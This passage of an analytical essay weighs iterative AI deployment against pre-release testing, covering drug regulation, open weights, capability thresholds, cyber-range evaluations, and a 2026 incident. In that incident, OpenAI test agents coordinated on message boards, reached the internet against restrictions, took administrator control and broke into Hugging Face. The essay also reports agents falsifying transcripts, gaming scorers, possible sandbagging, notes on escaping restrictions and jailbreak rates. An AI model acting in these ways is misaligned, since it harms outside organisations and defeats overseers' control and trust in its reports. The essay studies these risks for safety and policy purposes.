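A larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026) by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, found a lower rate of such events, with 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 (23%) having one. The researchers examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened monitoring had made a difference. Among drugs that had an event within five years of approval, the median time to that event fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But after accounting for differences between the drugs, they found no clear change in the time to the first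 event across all of them, so the law's effect remains uncertain.

Drugs approved on weaker evidence seem to have more safety problems discovered afterwards. The FDA can give drugs for serious illnesses accelerated approval based on early signs of benefit. In the 2017 study, these drugs had about 2.2 times the rate of later safety events of other drugs, after adjustment for other differences. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way had a later safety action, but this count includes ordinary new warnings, so it isn't comparable with the 32%. Patients with few other options may reasonably accept that risk, but the same argument is harder to make for a chatbot that helps with homework.

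Mizrahi's charge is only partly fair to AI companies. OpenAI ran private trials of GPT-3, and it tested its sycophantic update on a small group before releasing it to everyone. But no regulator had to approve the results, and the trial of the update mainly measured whether people liked it, which doesn't show that it was safe.

Even medical AI often reaches patients without a clinical trial. Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* describes a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI medical devices. Most of the devices that public companies later recalled had never been clinically tested, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance. One of the researchers said that if AI hasn't been tested on people before it is used, it is in effect being tested on the people who receive it.

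Opponents of drug-style approval ask what "proven safe" would mean for a general-purpose model, who would decide, and how long the proof would take. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a faster diagnosis. This is a good objection to requiring years of trials for every chatbot, but a much weaker one to trials for systems that could do severe damage, because releasing an unsafe one may do far more harm than waiting.

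Another objection, which Hoque makes in *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, is that drug regulation is the wrong model for AI because drugs are slow and expensive to develop and, as physical products, easier to control. But his point about recall supports Mizrahi's argument, since a product that nobody can recall needs more testing before release. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, studies the FDA for lessons about regulating products before sale but doesn't propose copying it for AI.

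### The Collingridge dilemma

Medicine and aviation had to change after people were already using them. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such changes are hard: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

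Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were plain, but so much else depended on the car that it was hard to change. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that technologies become entrenched because changing one means changing many others.

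The adoption-first claim resembles the first half of the dilemma, and people who rely on it tend to forget the second half. Once hospitals and banks have built their systems around a model, its developer can't withdraw it without disrupting them. A release can also have effects that outlast the product. thezvi describes the launch of ChatGPT as setting off a great increase in interest in AI and spending on it. The investment and competition would continue even if OpenAI switched ChatGPT off.

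Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), note that a system made of many small units leaves more options than one built around a few large ones. Iterative deployment follows the same advice when each release is small and the developer can withdraw it.

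Croy pointed out that judging whether a decision will be easy to correct requires predicting roughly what could go wrong, which Collingridge thought was impossible early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from petrol cars, because they didn't foresee the pollution. Croy replied that early ignorance is usually only partial. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of petrol cars.

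*Social Control of Technological Risks* supports him with the record of environmental regulation. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as emitting a known pollutant, and regulators can prepare for those. Many governments allowed polluting cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later, which worked tolerably well because the environment mostly didn't collapse in the meantime. Some AI risks are also familiar. For example, companies already deal with phishing emails, so they can prepare for more of them before a model that could write them is released.

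### When it is safe to learn from use

Collingridge's idea of an easily corrected decision and the protections in medical trials suggest four conditions for learning safely from use. Somebody must notice the failures, people must be able to survive them, the developer must be able to reverse them, and those exposed to them need protection.

Failures are hard to notice when they are pleasant, as flattery is, or when the harm is slow. AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can monitor conversations as they happen. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within five days, while a typical drug in the JAMA study took years to get its first warning. But AI companies replace their models every few months. If some use of a chatbot did damage that took four years to appear, the model responsible would probably have been retired by then, and people would have spent those years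 using its successors.

A small release keeps failures survivable if each one harms only the person using the system, but not if one failure can spread, as with the earlier invented agent whose rare disasters cost $10 billion each. Running that agent fewer times gives it fewer chances to fail but doesn't make a disaster smaller. The developer of such a system has to limit what it can reach, for instance by cutting off its access to outside networks, as well as how many people can use it.

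A developer can stop further harm quickly by withdrawing a system, but may be unable to repair the harm already done. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, for example, but it couldn't undo any impulsive decision a user had made on the flattering version's advice.

People in a drug trial agree to take part and know that the drug is experimental. A company can ask the first users of an AI system for the same kind of consent and let them leave whenever they like. It can't get consent from the person who receives a scam email written with its model, or from the owner of a computer that its agent attacks. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". That reasonably describes a release that puts strangers at risk without any safeguard for them,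 but it is too harsh for a small trial with informed volunteers.

### Why releasing the weights changes the argument

All of this assumes that the developer can take the model back. It usually can if the model runs on the developer's own computers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, close accounts, change the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. It loses these powers if it publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, and keep it.

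Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault does $10,000 of harm a day and the developer discovers it after five days. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can remove the fault, and the harm totals $50,000. If the developer has published the weights, it can also publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. If half of the use continues on old copies, the fault keeps doing $5,000 of harm a day, or about $1.8 million a year. People who want the fault because it helps them do something forbidden have the most reason to keep the old copy.

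The developer would also have more trouble discovering the fault, since it can't see conversations on other people's machines. The safeguards it trained into the model may not last. OpenAI warns that anyone deciding whether to share weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, including through further training. thezvi concludes that developers who keep the weights can responsibly be much more aggressive with iterative deployment, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

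Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, gave its models away. He defended this to TIME by arguing that such models had been available for several years without the massive misuse people had predicted, and that society had accepted similar risks from the printing press. The record he cites is reasonable evidence about the models of 2023 and earlier. But releasing models this way weakens his comparison with airliners, because once thousands of people have copied a model, no one can withdraw it the way an airline can ground a jet after a crash.

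Published weights help outsiders find faults, as they helped Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures. A developer can get some of this benefit by giving selected researchers access to the model on its own computers.

A developer can put off publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, until it has learned from earlier stages of release that can be reversed. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2. The delay is useful only if the developer is prepared to keep the weights private when the early stages go badly. It doesn't protect against abilities that users discover after publication, because by then other people have their own copies.

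## Catastrophic risks that depend on capability

Critics of the proportionality claim think that whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a long shutdown of a power grid, depends mainly on what it can do. A model that lacks the necessary ability poses no such risk however many people use it, but one user may be enough if the model has that ability.

### The threshold model

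The critics' argument is easier to examine if the per-use failure rate p has two parts. Some share of uses, a, are attempts to cause a given catastrophe, whether by a user or by the system itself. Each attempt has some chance, k, of succeeding because of the system's help. (An attack that would have succeeded anyway doesn't count.) Then p = a × k, and the formula for rare failures gives:

chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses = 1 − (1 − a × k)ⁿ

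In the threshold model, k stays close to zero until the system's capability reaches some level, and then rises steeply.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million uses of an AI system is an attempt to cause a catastrophe, and that one in a billion of these attempts succeeds with a weak system but one in ten succeeds with a strong system.

| Number of uses | Chance of catastrophe, weak system | Chance of catastrophe, strong system |
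|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | almost 100% |

A thousand uses of the strong system carry 100 times the risk of a billion uses of the weak one.

Use still matters much above the threshold, because more users mean more chances of misuse. Going from a thousand uses of the strong system to a million raises the chance of catastrophe almost a thousandfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 9.5%. The increase slows after that only because a probability can't exceed 100%. The claim that risk is proportional to use is therefore roughly right for a strong system while the chance of catastrophe is small.

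The chance of catastrophe also depends on who the first users are. If one of the first thousand uses is an attempt to cause one, the chance is 10% instead of 1 in 10,000. Developers can reduce the share of such attempts by vetting the first users. Letting anybody sign up may attract people who have been waiting for such a tool.

One reason to expect catastrophic risk to rise steeply with capability is that a long attack can fail at any step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the system has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 80%, the whole attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.8³²). The attack's success rate rises to 3% if the chance per step is 90%, 19% if it is 95%, and 73% if it is 99%. Improving from 90% to 99% per step, which would look modest on a test of single steps, makes the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed. If the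 system can retry failed steps, the steep rise would begin at a lower success rate per step.

Some dangers may grow gradually with capability. If a system mostly saves a skilled person some time, each improvement may add only a little to the chance of success, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

If k is close to zero, a developer can use an inability argument, which is one kind of safety case, to judge the risk of that catastrophe before anyone adopts the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

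A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires this inability argument to hold even if the developer published the model's weights and removed every restriction. A developer who can show this doesn't need to know how many people will use the model, what they will want, or whether the safeguards work. A proven inability is therefore close to being a safety property of the model itself, although Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that safety is not a property of a model.

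The argument also avoids waiting for rare events, because a tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model can break into a particular server. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set a target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, confirming this from the operating record alone would take about 30 million years without such an event.

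*Safety Cases* describes the usual steps for showing that a system can't cause a catastrophe. A red team, a group that acts as attackers, lists the ways users or the system itself could cause it. The team then designs proxy tasks that are safer and easier than the real attacks, so that a system unable to do the tasks couldn't carry out the attacks either. The developer trains the system further on these tasks, for instance by showing it how people do them, and checks that it still fails.

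Besides showing that the system fails the proxy tasks, the developer has to show that the extra training draws out whatever ability the system has, that the system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

A model's full ability is difficult to measure, partly because the result can depend on how much text the tester lets it produce. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of hard tasks, allowing each attempt 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Scores rose substantially in subjects including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, so testing this year's model with a budget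 that was adequate for last year's may badly understate its ability.

Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and its own tests have had the same problem. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, the latest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it would be a bad choice for showing that a model is incapable, because an attacker can use more tokens.

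A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose. Training it on correct answers should make this harder, but the developer needs evidence that the training works on a model that is holding back. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tells developers to lower their confidence if similar tests have missed an ability before. It also warns against circular evidence, such as a test whose designers assumed the model lacked the ability.

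People can also make a model more capable after release by giving it better tools or training it further. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvement in tools and prompts, along with some extra training. The developer has to write a new safety case once the margin is used up.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this whole approach mostly justifies a model at release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. They also say that *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks, gives too little argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack. I think both criticisms are fair, but neither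 supports the adoption-first claim, because these engineers want developers to start assessing safety earlier than they do now and to continue after release.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The best public evidence for a capability threshold comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

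In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a multi-step cyber test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

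A month later the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which the earlier version had never done. An inability argument about Cooling Tower would have been correct in April but wrong in May, even though no model had been released under a new name.

The ability then spread to other models. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the cyber range The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It was clearly weaker than the leading American models, completing 17 steps on average compared with their 28.5. But its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and four other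 publicly released models had already finished the range.

One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If the true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt with GLM-5.2, another model with published weights, costs about $46. However, a real company might notice the early failures, whereas nobody was monitoring the simulated one.

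That study also found that the best models with published weights performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who restricts a dangerous model to a few trusted users may therefore give the rest of the world several months to prepare. After that, people may be able to download a similar model, and no company can limit who uses it.

### A harder network

The Last Ones was a weak target, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

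GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

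The threshold model predicts the change from no successes with Sol to only successes with Astra. A broader test shows a more gradual improvement. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, gave both models 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The two results are compatible because a model can improve steadily across many separate problems and still go from never to always succeeding at one long task that requires solving several of them.

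The institute's failed prediction is a problem for inability arguments. The safety margin in such an argument depends on a forecast of how much models will improve, and the people who built this test expected it to last much longer than it did.

Solving Zero Energy is still some way from causing a catastrophe. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No human or AI defenders were trying to stop the attack, and an important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they had no passwords. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade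 a capable security team.

The test also omitted better tools, a larger budget and a human helper, any of which might have improved the models' performance. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### When a developer can no longer show inability

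OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, has two capability thresholds. At the High level, the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them while it is still developing the model. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
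- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Neither condition includes the number of users. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It hadn't shown that Astra had the ability, but it could no longer use the inability argument. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

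Between those dates, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. The answers might have leaked into its training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of the protected area where a browser runs web pages, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account.

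These are OpenAI's judgements about its own product, and an AI company may gain from making its model sound powerful. But the classification also hurt OpenAI by delaying parts of Astra's development and release. The Zero Energy result three months later also supports the classification, because taking over that network without a planted route comes close to the framework's description of a new attack on a well-protected target.

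Two days after the classification, OpenAI released Astra broadly, though it at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The company was now claiming that its safeguards would prevent serious harm, rather than that the model couldn't cause it. Buhl and colleagues had suggested moving to this kind of argument once a model is too capable for the earlier claim.

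The number of uses matters much more to this kind of argument. On a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse and restricts risky accounts. Someone who gets forbidden help would also still have to carry out the attack. Even so, a million users will try more tricks than a thousand, and somebody may publish one that works.

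OpenAI also wants safeguards against the model taking harmful actions that no user asked for. The model could take such actions inside the company before release, so adding the safeguards at release would be too late.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Biological risk from AI also has capability thresholds. By August 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to their strongest models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Models were already outscoring experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but it was less clear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to carry out a working experiment.

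Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of the time along with the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. The models had no safety filters that might have blocked their answers.

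Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

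The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test can overstate what a model adds in practice. It is weaker evidence that the models added nothing, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

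Other results leaned towards some benefit from AI. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

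A modest benefit of this kind fits the threshold model poorly. If 1,000 beginners each attempted something with a 1% chance of success, AI help that made success 1.4 times as likely would raise the average number of successes from 10 to 14. With ten times as many people trying, there would be 40 extra successes instead of 4. So risk could grow in proportion to use even below any capability threshold, provided the attempts had some chance of succeeding without AI.

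The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and the participants did the tasks separately. But the models are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. An expert who can spot a wrong answer might gain more than a beginner, and someone using a model connected to automated laboratory equipment might also gain more.

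A model with the right tools can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a biological attack needs a person to do the lab work. A good result on a realistic simulated network is therefore better evidence of real ability than a good result on a biology exam, although real defenders may still stop the attack.

The researchers' method matters as much as their result for the adoption-first claim. They studied what people could do with AI by observing 153 volunteers in a supervised laboratory, on tasks chosen to stand in for dangerous ones, so they didn't need to wait to see what the public would do. A developer could run a similar trial before releasing a new model, though eight weeks is a long time when developers replace their models every few months.

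### What existing rules count

OpenAI's thresholds follow the critics' theory because they depend on what a model can do. Laws follow it less consistently because lawmakers need something that companies can count and regulators can check, often computing power, users or money.

| Rule | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic presumption | Calculations used to train the model | More than 10²⁵ |
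| EU AI Act, reach criterion | Registered business users in the EU | At least 10,000 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | At least 45 million |
| California's SB 53, basic duties | Calculations used to train the model | More than 10²⁶ |
| California's SB 53, further duties | The developer's yearly revenue, as well as the calculations | More than $500 million |

The AI Act combines both theories. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, regardless of how many users it has. A developer can work out the figure before training ends, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. Its criteria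 include the number of users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market, which the Act presumes once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

The threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Platforms that reach it must assess the risks they pose to society, such as effects on elections and public health. A count of users makes sense for harms of this kind, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from a model that can break into a power company, because such a model could do its damage with only one customer.

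Two American state laws on the most powerful models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set developers' duties by training computation and revenue, not by number of users. SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties, including publishing how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The RAISE Act uses similar criteria.

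A company's revenue is a poor measure of how widely any one of its models is used, although popular products do make money. A high-revenue company's new model meets the revenue test before anyone uses it, while a start-up's equally capable model doesn't, even if millions of people download it for free. The test makes more sense as a way to spare small companies expensive paperwork than as a measure of danger.

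Training calculations are a better guide to capability, since models trained with more computing power have usually been able to do more, but they are still a rough guide. McFadyen and colleagues found that the same trained model can solve harder problems when it uses more computing power to answer, which a count of training calculations leaves out. Models trained with equal computing power can also be good at different things. Two such models could fall on opposite sides of OpenAI's Critical threshold if one developer trained its model mainly to find security flaws and the other mainly to write fiction.

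## Harm from models before public release

An unreleased model has no customers, so it would count as harmless under a rule based on the number of users. In July 2026, agents running mostly on such a model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing the model at the time and had never planned to release it.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent must exploit a particular weakness in software and retrieve hidden data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it will need before release.

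Most of the activity came from agents running on a research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it ran the agents without protections that its customers' versions have: the usual safeguards against hacking, the standing instructions, and the system that automatically reviews an agent's actions. It had also made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests (OpenAI, 2026). The company's monitors, which read models' chains of thought, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations.

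The main remaining protection was isolation. Each agent worked on a separate virtual computer without direct internet access, though it could use an internal service for installing software. OpenAI didn't intend the agents to communicate with one another.

Some of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness couldn't be exploited in the way the task required. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

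### From the first signs to the attack

The first signs appeared two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the software service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access.

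On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to exchange messages and probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so it took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders of its response still didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating.

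*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following week. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them, stuck on an impossible task, set up a new message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

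The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automatic scorer to reject any flag that an agent hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer was probably the more important motive.

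OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents attacked another company to get past this nonexistent check, and their scores didn't improve.

### What the agents reached

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took full control of at least one server, copied four private code repositories, and obtained more credentials and some internal data.

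The agents also got into an application that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have harmed many more people.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

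### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code, even though the requests came from the victims. So they switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers.

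Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. Meanwhile, agents still active inside OpenAI gained full administrator access to a group of research computers, which OpenAI's security monitoring flagged on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the exposed credentials and was told that they had already been revoked. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, 13 days after the new message board appeared.

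OpenAI calculates that its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. That estimate is for the monitors it had in late August, after it had studied the incident for weeks, so the July version might have done worse. The warning would have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and the staff on call in June had decided not to do so.

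### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' work. This was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They couldn't run the prototype themselves. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report, although they say they noted anything important that it removed.

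The investigators took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, and that they stand by their conclusions.

The transcripts were not completely reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had made the record show one action while the computer carried out another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But more extensive deception would have been harder to find, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule it out.

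### Similar incidents

Other tests have affected outsiders too. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Tondapu's *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*. Tondapu runs a software company and isn't an independent investigator, but he says the conditions were unusual, with weakened safeguards or badly configured test environments.

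In another case, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access) during cyber testing that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The paper places this case and two others involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. In all three, a model took actions that nobody had specifically authorised against real systems.

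More cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light in the weeks after its report. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention agents that used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a public software repository and tried to upload malware. These cases, along with the long-running model that published its contest entry on GitHub, suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident.

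They don't provide a failure rate, though. Calculating one would require the number of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong and a way to find incidents that nobody noticed.

### Other ways an unreleased model can do harm

An unreleased model could hurt people outside the company if an agent running on it escaped, but also if somebody stole it. A developer may keep a version without safeguards for research, and a thief who copied that version wouldn't need to trick it into helping with harmful requests. As with published weights, the developer couldn't control who used it.

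Employees could also misuse a model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how an insider might use an unrestricted version to organise a large cyberattack or help hand the model's weights to a foreign government. Very few people have this access, which lowers the chance that one of them is malicious. But a malicious employee wouldn't face the refusals and account checks that stop many members of the public.

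Damage to the next model is harder to detect. AI companies increasingly use their current models to write research code and monitor new models in training. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code. If a model introduced small errors into experiments or left out inconvenient results, researchers might struggle to notice because they don't know in advance what the right results are.

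Transformer's article says a model is more likely to interfere with oversight in this way as a side effect of trying too hard to complete its instructions than because it aims to harm people. The article also cites a Reuters report that a model inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how agents could escape the company's restrictions.

Ordinary mistakes in training can have a similar effect, and one may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that during a training run that helped produce the prototype, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them. Nobody caught some of this cheating, so the training process rewarded it. OpenAI had also trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could use the first message board. In July, agents running on the prototype built a new message board.

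When an unreleased model causes harm through a released product, it is difficult to relate the harm to how much the model was used. Suppose 1,000 researchers use an internal model that introduces a flaw into a product with 800 million users. The harm would appear to come from the product and would grow with the product's use, although the public never used the model that caused it.

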